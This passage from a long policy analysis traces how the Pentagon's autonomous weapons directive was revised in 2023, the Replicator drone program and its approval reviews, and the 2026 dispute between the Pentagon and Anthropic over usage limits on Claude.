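In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued over the commission's closed meetings and unpublished records. Government lawyers first argued that the commission was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. After losing that argument, they claimed that an agency could not also be an advisory committee required to meet in public. In June 2020 a federal judge ruled that it could be both. The commission then held public meetings, more than a year into its work.

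### A private successor

The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt used his philanthropic money to found the Special Competitive Studies Project and continue the commission's work. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's executive director, became the project's head, and its advisers have included Work and Michèle Flournoy, who co-founded CNAS. Unlike the commission, the project is private, so it has no duty to hold open meetings or release its records.

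The project has pushed harder for autonomy than the commission did. *Offset-X*, its 2023 strategy, whose title recalls Work's program at the Pentagon, called for dispersed forces in which people and large numbers of machines fight together, and for defenses against an enemy's autonomous systems. Much of this had already appeared in the think-tank papers of 2014, but its backers now included a former deputy secretary of defense and a former head of Google.

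## What changed in the 2023 directive, and who argued for it?

The Pentagon revised the directive because its own rules for policy documents required it to. The expiry clause that officials deleted in 2017 had been standard wording, and the same clause appeared in an instruction on managing policy documents that the Department of Defense (2012) issued two months before the directive. Deleting the clause did not end the obligation because, according to Human Rights Watch, the 2019 version of that instruction still required officials to update or cancel every directive within ten years.

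Michael Horowitz, who ran the revision, told reporters in January 2023 that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, Breaking Defense reported. The rule set a deadline for officials to act, but they could have canceled the directive or reissued it almost unchanged. They did have to update the list of approving officials, because in 2018 the Pentagon had abolished the post of one of the three officials who had to approve autonomous weapons and divided the work between two new under secretaries.

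### Horowitz, Allen and the case for clarity

Horowitz joined the Pentagon in April 2022 as the first director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Colin Kahl, then the under secretary for policy, had created the office to bring together policy work on AI, autonomy, hypersonic weapons, lasers and biotechnology. Horowitz came from the University of Pennsylvania, where he had studied why some armed forces adopt new technology faster than others. He also had long-standing ties to CNAS, having written its papers on human control with Scharre. CNAS's *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021) lists him as a speaker at an event on how rival countries could lower the risk of accidents with military AI.

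In May 2022, within weeks of arriving, he told Breaking Defense that he wanted to revise the directive to reflect the department's current thinking, though he called its basic approach sound. A month later, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon identifies early focus areas for autonomous weapons policy update*, he named two problems to address first. The review process referred to offices that no longer existed, and the text predated the Pentagon's AI principles and its new Chief Digital and AI Office. He called the office titles an almost entirely "technocratic" matter.

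Gregory Allen published his paper for CSIS that June. He had been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and, according to his MWC Barcelona speaker biography, had earlier been an adjunct fellow at CNAS. He agreed with Horowitz that the directive needed no broad rewrite, but complained that people inside the Pentagon did not understand it, citing Colonel Pelini's mistake about counter-drone weapons as one example.

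Allen asked the Pentagon to settle four questions:

- Does it matter for the review whether a weapon is "AI-enabled", a term the Pentagon used but had never defined?
- Does a weapon need a new review each time its developers retrain its software?
- Which features make a weapon autonomous?
- Which weapons have to go through senior review?

Retraining was the hardest of these. Developers have to retrain a machine-learning program on new examples when the enemy's equipment or the terrain changes. If three of the Pentagon's most senior officials had to sign off on every retraining, a weapon would always be out of date, and Allen feared that the review would become an insurmountable barrier. He proposed that the officials instead approve the developers' process for collecting new data and testing each update, and list in advance the new features that would require another review. He compared this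 to how regulators handle software updates in cars.

The 2023 text at least partly met all four requests. It still does not define "AI-enabled", but it lists the extra checks that weapons with AI must pass. It requires a new review only when a weapon has changed substantially. It defines a "specific target group", which affects the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. It also includes a flowchart of the review process, much like the diagram in Allen's paper. Allen had asked the Pentagon to publish such a diagram in a separate handbook.

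The flowchart is the closest match, but the drafters may not have taken the idea from Allen. Horowitz had announced the revision before Allen's paper appeared, and Allen quoted one of Horowitz's interviews. Anyone trying to clarify a confusing process might also think of drawing it. In CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event that Allen hosted, Horowitz told Allen that he had written "persuasively" about the issue. This was a guest's friendly remark to his host, and Horowitz did not credit him with any provision. Allen probably strengthened the case for clarifying the policy, but the officials in charge already favored doing so.

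Scharre's influence on the new text is even harder to detect. Scharre (2023) annotated the new directive paragraph by paragraph for CNAS in *NOTEWORTHY*, and he sometimes had to guess at the drafters' reasons. For example, he thought it "safe to assume" that people inside the department had asked for more guidance, which suggests that he had not helped to write the new version.

### The two texts compared

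The directive grew from 15 pages to 24. The table lists the main differences between the 2012 and 2023 versions.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | The same words |
| Person in charge of the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator", defined as a person |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other conditions |
| "Specific target group" | Not defined | Defined; excludes a general type of target |
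| Approval before development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Approval before fielding | The same three officials | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
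| Conditions to check in the two reviews | 11 | 14 |
| Uses exempt from senior review | Three | Four |
| Who can request a waiver | The three approving officials together | Any one of the approving officials |
| AI | Not mentioned | Must follow the Pentagon's AI principles |

The 2023 directive replaced "human operator" with "operator", which its new glossary defines as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Scharre joked that nobody needed to worry about "bots controlling bots". The drafters also replaced "manned" and "unmanned", and a Pentagon official told campaigners that this was deliberate.

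Scharre considered the definition of a specific target group the most important clarification. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets or groups that an operator has selected, so the size of a permissible "group" determines how much the weapon may do by itself. Under the 2012 text, a program manager could have argued that "enemy tanks of this model" was a group. The new definition rules that out but leaves some cases unsettled, such as the scattered tank formation described earlier.

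### Where the rules became stricter

The 2012 text limited only how long an attack could last. Under the 2023 text, the weapon must also stay within the intended area and meet any other relevant constraint. Scharre concluded that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography", though the 2023 text does not limit how large the area may be.

Before development starts, the approving officials must now also check that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Two other new checks concern the AI principles and apply only to weapons with AI. Developers must test whether they can quickly reprogram these weapons with new data. Before any autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service, tests must show that its developers can correct unintended behavior in time.

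A weapon that changes needs a new review if it differs substantially from the approved version in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets, or expected enemy countermeasures. Presumably a program that learns to recognize the same radar more reliably would not need another review, while one that also learns to attack trucks would. But the directive does not define "substantially", so someone has to decide in each case. Human Rights Watch thought this rule might answer an old criticism of the first armed drones, which had escaped proper review because they entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

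Several changes closed gaps in procedure. Scharre wrote that the 2012 version hadn't made clear where to apply for a review or whom to ask whether a weapon needed one. The purchasing process also had no step at which officials had to consider the question. Under the new text, requests go to the under secretary for policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, then Horowitz. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding.

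The new Autonomous Weapon System Working Group advises the military services on whether a weapon needs review and helps the approving officials, but has no vote. Its members come from offices that include the Pentagon's lawyers, testers and AI specialists. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that its job was putting "the paper package together" for the senior officials. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, thought the group would be useful because the questions are technical and differ greatly from one weapon to another, but said much would depend on who sat on it.

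The drafters also defined "fielding" for the first time, as making a weapon available for operational use, even if it is a prototype and whatever purchasing route the program followed. A service can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon an experiment and sending it to war. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology stage, which in early 2023 included even the most advanced programs, such as the Air Force's drones that fly alongside fighters.

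### Where the rules became looser

The 2023 directive broadened the exemption for defensive weapons. In 2012 a supervised weapon had to be at the manned base or on the platform it defended. The new text also allows "networked defense", in which the weapon can be far from the base or ship it protects. Scharre pointed out that the old rule had in effect guaranteed that people would be beside the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

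According to Breaking Defense, a remote weapon may now keep firing if the network fails and its supervisor can no longer see what is happening. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also lead to deaths if the weapon makes a mistake, as the Patriots did in 2003. The directive does not address this case directly. Its definition of a supervised weapon requires that operators be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and a weapon that loses its link easily might not meet that definition. The 2012 text had a rule for lost links, but it covered only semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, and the drafters removed it. Removing it probably made little difference, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and therefore needs review unless another exemption applies.

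The other addition is a new exemption for supervised autonomous weapons that defend drones and uncrewed ships by attacking equipment. Scharre noticed that it omits the limits on weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles, which must be for "local defense" against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Kallenborn thought the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without any senior official having approved the weapon, as long as it targeted the tanks and not the people inside them.

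The 2023 directive softened some testing rules. The old text required a regression test after every software change. The new one requires the "best-available" methods and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon's director of operational testing. Scharre approved of this because the technology moves fast. The change also eases the conflict with the Defense Science Board's 2016 advice on modular software.

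The 2023 directive made the waiver easier to request. Under the 2012 directive, the under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs made the request together. Scharre noticed that the drafters had changed "and" to "or", so in theory any one of the approving officials can now ask the deputy secretary to waive the review in an urgent case. The drafters also dropped the phrase that had protected legal reviews from the waiver. But a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military services to review the legality of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon they buy or modify. The deputy secretary can now waive the step at which senior officials confirm that this legal review has been done.

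### A radar-hunting drone on the flowchart

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over an area 20 kilometers wide for three hours, detects radar signals and compares them with a stored library. When a signal matches an enemy air-defense radar, the drone dives into the radar and explodes. Nobody approves the individual attack, but an operator can call the drone off.

The flowchart contains four questions, and a yes to any of them exempts the weapon from senior review:

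1. Has a previous senior review already covered the weapon, or will the Army use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon? No. The drone is new, and its operator has chosen an area and a type of target, not a particular radar. Just Security reads the word "particular" in the directive's examples as a sign that a class like "any armored vehicle" is too broad. "Any enemy radar" is no narrower.
2. Is it a supervised weapon that defends people on a base, ship or other platform against a fast or massive attack by hitting equipment? No. The drone has a supervisor and hits equipment, but it goes out hunting.
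3. Does it defend drones or uncrewed ships? No.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment? No, because it explodes.

The drone therefore needs senior review. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to verify seven things. The Army would probably argue that commanders exercise human judgment when they choose the area, the time and the contents of the signal library. The Army would also have to show what the drone does when the three hours run out, how it avoids hitting an airport's radar or a friendly one, and how engineers will test it against an enemy who switches radars off or sets up decoys. The drone would need a preliminary legal review too. The check on AI does not apply if the drone matches signals by fixed rules, without AI. After development, the under secretaries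 for policy and for acquisition and sustainment and the vice chairman would judge the weapon by its test results.

If the drone instead sent each radar's location to an operator and attacked only after the operator approved that target, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt. It would still fly, listen and identify radars by itself, but a person would select each target. The Army would only have to document the reason for the exemption. If engineers added a setting that let the drone choose targets when the enemy jammed its radio link, the weapon would have an autonomous mode and the Army would need the senior approvals.

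Whether a drone that defends a base needs review depends on how it does so. A drone that circles near the base and dives into incoming missiles when it detects their radar seekers would be exempt, provided that an operator can stop it and the attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. Under the 2023 text, the drone and its operator could both be elsewhere on the network. A drone that flies 100 kilometers to destroy the radar guiding those missiles would need review even if its commander considers the mission defensive, because it is not intercepting an attack near the base.

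The result is less certain if the same drone protects an uncrewed ship. No local defense condition applies there, so the Army could argue that destroying any radar that tracks the ship counts as "defending" it. The chart does not make clear how far that argument extends, and this is the gap that worried Kallenborn.

### What the critics objected to

Most of the criticism came from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which jointly reviewed the new text in February 2023, and from Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association. But Human Rights Watch welcomed the limit on geographic area, and Klare acknowledged that the AI principles had made the requirements stricter in some sense.

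Their oldest complaint was that the directive still did not define an "appropriate level" of human judgment or say who decides what is appropriate. The directive does partly settle who decides. The three approving officials make that judgment for weapons that go through senior review, but nobody outside the normal testing and purchasing process has to make it for exempt weapons. Pentagon officials left "appropriate" flexible on purpose. Scharre had reason to expect the phrase to survive because American delegates had built their position at the UN around it, and he wrote that changing it would have been "very significant".

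The critics also objected to the waiver, and Scharre largely agreed with them on the facts, calling it "an escape clause from the approval process entirely". Horowitz defended the system by arguing that senior review comes on top of the testing and legal checks that every weapon must pass. That is a fair answer for a weapon whose testing is complete, but a weaker one for a weapon the military needs urgently, since urgency is also the usual reason for cutting tests short.

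The deletion of "control" caused the sharpest disagreement. The 2012 text referred eleven times to "loss of control" of a weapon. The 2023 text refers instead to "unauthorized parties interfering" with it. Human Rights Watch linked this change to the American delegates' resistance to "human control" in Geneva, and argued that control is the better word because it covers the physical ability to act as well as mental judgment. An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners at a January 30 briefing that the drafters had removed the word "for technical accuracy" because people kept asking how control differed from judgment.

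Both sides have a point. In three of the eleven places, the old text clearly meant an enemy or intruder taking over the weapon, and the new wording covers that danger well. In the other eight, the old text did not name a cause, so it also covered a weapon that stopped responding to its own crew. The new text deals with that case only through its general rules on failures. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires that "operator control is retained" over the choice of targets.

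Human Rights Watch also thought the new definition of an "unintended engagement" was too narrow. The old one covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators had not meant to attack, and the new one replaced that phrase with "against". The group feared that officials would no longer have to guard against a weapon that hits its intended target but harms civilians indirectly, for example by damaging infrastructure they depend on. The Pentagon official answered that the drafters had meant to broaden the definition. The change matters less than the group suggested, because both versions also include unacceptable collateral damage. The group's objection that "will" had replaced "shall" was weaker still, since the Pentagon's style guide forbids "shall" in all such documents.

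Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, focused on another phrase. The old text required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the new one requires measures that "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. Scharre also noted the change and called the new wording "a softer requirement". Klare counted six uses of the new phrase and none in the old text, but this count makes the change look bigger than it is. Four of the six uses are in rules about monitoring weapons after they or their surroundings change, which the 2012 text did not have, and the chapter on testing still begins with a duty "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. "Sufficient confidence" is also more accurate, because no test can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave in a war. Someone still has to decide what is sufficient, and the directive tasks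 the under secretary for research and engineering with overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability but doesn't set any.

Klare argued more broadly that clearer rules would make autonomous weapons easier to approve. He told Breaking Defense that the flowchart and the working group were meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". Scharre also thought the new version made reviews easier to carry out, but he saw that as an improvement.

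Horowitz did not really dispute this. He called the revision "not a major policy change" and stressed that the same level of officials still had to approve the weapons, which he later described as "a huge bureaucratic lift". But he also wanted the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster. In FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, he said the United States needed to act with "responsible speed". Two weeks after the release, according to Nextgov's *DOD Official* (2023), he talked about getting technology to the battlefield sooner "in a safe and responsible way". He and Klare disagreed instead about whether the United States should be building such weapons at all.

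That disagreement is clearest in the new glossary, where minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not "never engaging targets". Scharre took this to mean that nobody expects zero failures. Human Rights Watch replied that never engaging targets might be the right policy for weapons that attack people or operate without meaningful human control. The 2023 directive allows both kinds if senior officials approve them.

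## Did the approval process matter when autonomous systems were bought at scale?

Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the revised directive in January 2023. On August 28 she announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months. These could include aircraft, boats, undersea vehicles, ground robots and satellites. The Pentagon called them "attritable", meaning that commanders could accept losing them. Replicator looked like the directive's first big test because, if many of the machines were autonomous weapons, officials would soon have to run an approval process that, as far as the public knew, nobody had ever used.

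### The case for numbers

Hicks wanted Replicator to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that cheap drones would spread U.S. combat power over many machines, and that an enemy might have to spend an expensive interceptor on each one.

Think tanks had argued this since 2014, when Work and Brimley wrote *20YY* and Scharre wrote about swarms. Scharre, by now CNAS's director of studies, repeated the argument to a House subcommittee in October 2023. In his written testimony, *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change* (Scharre 2023), he listed his swarm paper as further reading and complained that the Pentagon should have acted "a decade ago". He could now point to the war in Ukraine, which was losing about 10,000 drones a month and replacing them with cheap commercial models. Russia's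 Orlan-10 scout drone was also cheap, at around $100,000, and Ukrainian troops often didn't shoot it down because their missiles were scarcer than the drones.

Both CSIS and CNAS had run war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that supported part of this case. In the games that CSIS published in January 2023, the United States and its allies usually stopped the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Such losses are a reason to want machines the military can replace. But the CSIS team's main advice on weapons was to buy more long-range anti-ship missiles. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the October hearing, shared that priority and feared that Replicator would take money from those missiles.

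Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, told the subcommittee that Replicator was "aiming at the wrong problem", according to the House Armed Services Committee's hearing record, *Can It Work?* (2024). He argued that trying to match China's numbers would fail because China would be fighting close to home and could produce targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them. He wanted drones that commanders could keep recombining in new ways, so that Chinese planners would never know what to prepare for. That would depend mostly on software to connect them, which he thought Replicator was neglecting.

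Officials have given think tanks little credit for the idea. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman 2026), an insiders' history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, does not mention the CNAS or CSIS war games. It traces the plan to a June 2023 suggestion by Hicks's innovation adviser, Joy Shanaberger, that the Pentagon make one big bet, and to a request from Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war over Taiwan. Its incoming commander, Adm. Samuel Paparo, wanted to fill the Taiwan Strait with uncrewed systems and create what he called a "hellscape".

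The best-documented link to think tanks is Michael Horowitz. He wrote for CNAS before he ran the office that revised the directive, and he also helped Hicks's team judge whether industry could deliver in two years. Hicks and Sherman call his advice on this "especially influential" and write that he had spent a decade advocating "precise mass", his term for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. The second round of purchases put much more emphasis on software for coordinating drones, as Clark had urged, but Hicks and Sherman do not credit him.

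### What a billion dollars bought

Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. Most of the details were secret. For fiscal 2024, Congress acknowledged only that it provided "more than $200,000,000", and Hicks and Sherman write that the real total was higher. Naming the budget lines would have revealed which kinds of drones the Pentagon was buying first. The Pentagon requested another $500 million for 2025, but Congress never passed a regular defense budget that year. A July 2025 law provided $500 million for the same kind of systems.

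More than 30 companies won contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defense contractors. The best-known purchase was AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles an area and then dives into its target. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, coordinated the effort, while the military services ran their own programs.

In December 2024 the unit's deputy director, Aditi Kumar, said at the Hudson Institute that Replicator was "in good shape" to provide thousands of systems by July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Replicator 'on Track' to Field Thousands of Cheap Drones Within Months*. The program missed that target. T.S. Allen, who had run its first phase, said at an event in August 2025 that his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" by the time he left early that summer (Brookings, 2025). He said thousands more were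 on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025). He nevertheless considered the mission accomplished (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*).

The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), which concluded that only hundreds had arrived by the target date. Hicks and Sherman left office in January 2025, before the deadline in late August, so they cannot say whether the program met its goal. Allen had a strong incentive to give a generous count, so "hundreds" is probably about right for early summer, though more drones may have arrived before the deadline.

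### How a drone could stay out of senior review

Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. An operator may still choose the targets for a drone that flies itself. The Pentagon hasn't published how it classified these systems, but the directive's rules suggest how each publicly named system could have avoided senior review.

| System | Purpose | Likely reason it needed no senior review |
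|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Attack | Semi-autonomous, if an operator selects each target |
| Anduril's Altius-600 | Scouting or attack, depending on what it carries | Semi-autonomous in use, if an operator makes the final call |
| Anduril's Ghost-X and Dive-LD; Performance Drone Works' C-100 | Mainly scouting, by air or under water | Outside the directive, if unarmed |
| Fortem's DroneHunter F700 | Intercepting other drones | Exempt as a defensive weapon, if an operator can stop it |

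Anduril had marketed the Altius drone as able to attack with a person only supervising. A weapon with such a mode counts as autonomous under the review rules, so the Altius could skip review only if the Pentagon's version lacked that mode or carried no weapon.

Software that coordinates drones makes it harder to tell semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. The Pentagon hired seven companies to write software that lets Replicator's drones work together, and one official said the aim was "to create lethal effects" against changing threats. Suppose an operator assigns ten attack drones to ten vehicles, and the software reassigns them when two of the vehicles drive away. If every drone still attacks a vehicle that the operator chose, the system is semi-autonomous. If the software adds an eleventh vehicle by itself, the system has selected a target. Such an update could bring an existing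 weapon under review, because the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior approval for autonomous weapons that were originally non-autonomous.

In September 2024 the Pentagon announced a second phase, Replicator 2, to defend bases against small drones. This phase is even less likely to have led to reviews, because a supervised weapon that shoots down drones attacking a base fits the defensive exemption almost exactly.

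If a Replicator weapon did need review, Adm. Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have been one of the three officials who had to approve it. He also led Replicator's steering group with Hicks, who could have waived the review in an urgent case. Their involvement would have helped a review move quickly, but it would have made the review a weaker check, because both wanted the program to succeed.

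### What the Pentagon would not say

The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly identified any weapon that has passed senior review, failed it or received a waiver. For the first ten years, officials were willing to say that there had been no reviews. In March 2019 a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense pointed out that this could mean that no weapon had qualified or that qualifying weapons had received waivers. In 2022 Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the department had triggered the full process, which makes secret waivers less likely. The Council on Foreign Relations reported the same year that, since the directive came out, nobody had developed or proposed a system subject to the review.

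After the 2023 revision, officials stopped answering questions about specific weapons. At a briefing five days after its release, an official told campaigners that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems", according to Human Rights Watch. Reporters who asked about Replicator got the same response. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, a spokesperson declined to discuss any weapon and did not say whether silence was now official policy. That November, Bajak (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

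The one exception came in August 2023, when a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop at a conference, "We have started that process," and added that the details were classified. This suggests that the Pentagon was reviewing at least one weapon by then, though the expert may only have meant that the new procedures were in use. Officials' silence proves little, because if they answered only when there had been no reviews, their first refusal to answer would reveal that one had taken place.

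Some members of Congress said they could not get enough information about Replicator, and the Pentagon began to brief them. In January 2026, five months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service still listed Replicator's compliance with the directive as an issue for Congress.

### Did the rule deter anyone?

Perhaps the rule worked, and there were few reviews because programs avoided building weapons that needed one. Allen, the CSIS analyst who had pressed for clearer rules in 2022, wrote that the developer of an autonomous weapon had to pass an "incredibly rigorous" review or find an exemption. A program manager with two years to deliver drones would have a strong reason to choose the exemption and leave targeting to an operator. Clark told the House subcommittee that the new rules would force Replicator to build complicated controls that let commanders and operators decide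 whether a drone would use lethal force. The directive does not require an operator to approve every attack, but a company that believed it did might build its drone to require that approval.

In 2025 Horowitz described the review as a "simple checklist" of things that any weapon should be able to do, and blamed myths and fear of bureaucracy for holding autonomy back. If he is right, the directive discouraged sound designs along with reckless ones, often because people had misread it. But the fear was not entirely a misunderstanding. Horowitz himself had earlier called the process "a huge bureaucratic lift", and it requires three of the most senior people in the Pentagon to sign off twice.

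The rule may also have applied to very little. Replicator needed products nearly ready in 2023, and Hicks's team looked for them in programs the services were already funding. Few companies had a reliable weapon that could pick its own targets, so the deadline alone would have favored drones with an operator in charge. The directive doesn't restrict research, prototypes or early experiments, so a service could work on autonomy for years before it needed anyone's approval.

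Accounts of what slowed Replicator down also suggest that senior review did not seriously delay it. Hicks and Sherman describe late budgets, delays over classification and wary military services, but not senior review. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard study based on 29 interviews, identified four main obstacles: shifting money between budgets, resistance and poor coordination in the services, maintenance, and testing facilities. Neither source is conclusive. Pentagon security reviewers cleared the Hicks and Sherman history before publication, and the Harvard researchers did not set out to study the risks of autonomous weapons. Still, if the review had seriously delayed Replicator, someone who wanted faster buying would probably have complained.

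The public evidence therefore slightly favors the view that the rule seldom applied, at least to Replicator. But if the rule deterred programs from pursuing autonomous weapons, it would have left few traces, and the records that could settle the question are inside the Pentagon. Since 2023, program offices have had to document why a weapon is exempt. The directive probably changed nothing if those documents show that a drone's software could not select targets, but it did have an effect if they show that engineers removed or switched off an autonomous mode to avoid review. The group that advises the services on whether a weapon needs review would also know which services asked for advice and then changed or dropped their plans.

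Foreign sales could also provide some evidence. If a manufacturer sold foreign customers a drone that picked its own targets but removed that feature for the Pentagon, U.S. rules would be a likely reason, though not the only one.

Even a count of reviews, refusals and waivers that named no weapons would help. Several refusals would show that officials were using their power to say no, while several waivers would mean that the military wanted autonomous weapons and skipped the review. A count of zero would fit either explanation, so Congress would also need the exemption records.

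### A new owner

By September 2025 the Pentagon had moved Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new organization under Special Operations Command, and in November it confirmed to The Washington Times (2025) that the entire portfolio had moved. According to a summary by DroneXL (2025), The Wall Street Journal reported that drones had repeatedly failed in testing and that officials had made mistakes in buying them. If so, ordinary testing, which even semi-autonomous weapons must pass, was a bigger obstacle for these drones than senior review.

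In December Paparo, by then the head of Indo-Pacific Command, said Replicator was still alive. According to Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025), the new group was running war games and working on larger, longer-range attack drones. These are more likely to need senior review than the small drones Replicator started with. An enemy can more easily cut the link to a drone that is farther from its operator, which strengthens the case for letting the drone choose its own targets.

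## How has policy moved since 2025, and do think tanks still shape it?

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and left the directive's text unchanged for almost a year and a half. In that time, he and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, refused to let suppliers limit how it uses their software, and asked Congress for far more money for autonomous weapons. Think tanks still publish proposals, but most of the people Hegseth has put in charge of autonomy come from technology companies, finance or special operations.

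### "Speed wins"

Days after his inauguration, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American "dominance" in AI a national goal. Hegseth quoted the order in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued as a memo on January 9, 2026. He ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force and named seven "pace-setting projects". In one of them, Swarm Forge, combat units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) to help run battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

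Hegseth announced the strategy at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, according to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a National Defense University commentary by Annett and Giordano. The Pentagon also planned to put Musk's AI model, Grok, on its classified and unclassified networks.

The public part of the strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, but several of its orders could affect how the directive works. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. The directive is not law, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it, including the testing rules. Hegseth did not name the directive as a barrier,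 and no such waiver is public. But Michael is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, so he now has to both enforce the safeguards and remove barriers.

Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release. That is reasonable for office software, but if a weapon relied on such a model, engineers might replace its central component several times a year. The 2023 directive requires a new senior review whenever a weapon's algorithms change substantially. In 2022, Gregory Allen proposed for CSIS that officials approve the method of updating a weapon instead of each update, which would suit this pace better than the current directive does.

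Hegseth wrote in the strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant AI systems that do not do quite what people want, or merely offices that have not agreed with one another.

The Pentagon had used the name "Responsible AI" for its work on the 2020 ethical principles. Hegseth used the same heading in his memo to call for models without ideological "tuning" or usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave the department 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He did not repeal the ethical principles, but he told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo.

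### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause led to a public fight within weeks. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, already had contracts with the Pentagon, whose analysts and planners used Claude on classified networks. The company did not allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), Anthropic enforced these limits in its contracts and through safeguards built into Claude.

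Pentagon officials wanted Anthropic to drop both limits and agree that the military could use its models "for any lawful purpose". They set a deadline of Friday, February 27. They argued that the law and the chain of command, not the company that sells a tool, govern how the military uses it. A few months later, a department official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the commanders, "not within the software itself".

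Anthropic refused the day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He thought autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without people, and that the guardrails such weapons would need do not exist. He wrote that he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making these systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

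Amodei also said that officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (which the government had never done to an American company), and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. He said the last two threats contradict each other, since one implies that Claude is dangerous and the other that it is essential. In Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), the company said the latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on its two concerns.

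The same day, more than 100 Google employees asked their company for similar limits on its Gemini models. In 2018, a much larger protest at Google made the company reluctant to continue with Project Maven and prompted the Pentagon to write its AI principles. In 2026, the Pentagon instead punished Anthropic, the company that objected, with measures in February and March that Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as "unprecedented coercive actions". Even so, the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran during the dispute, according to an early March Washington Post report cited in the April report from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

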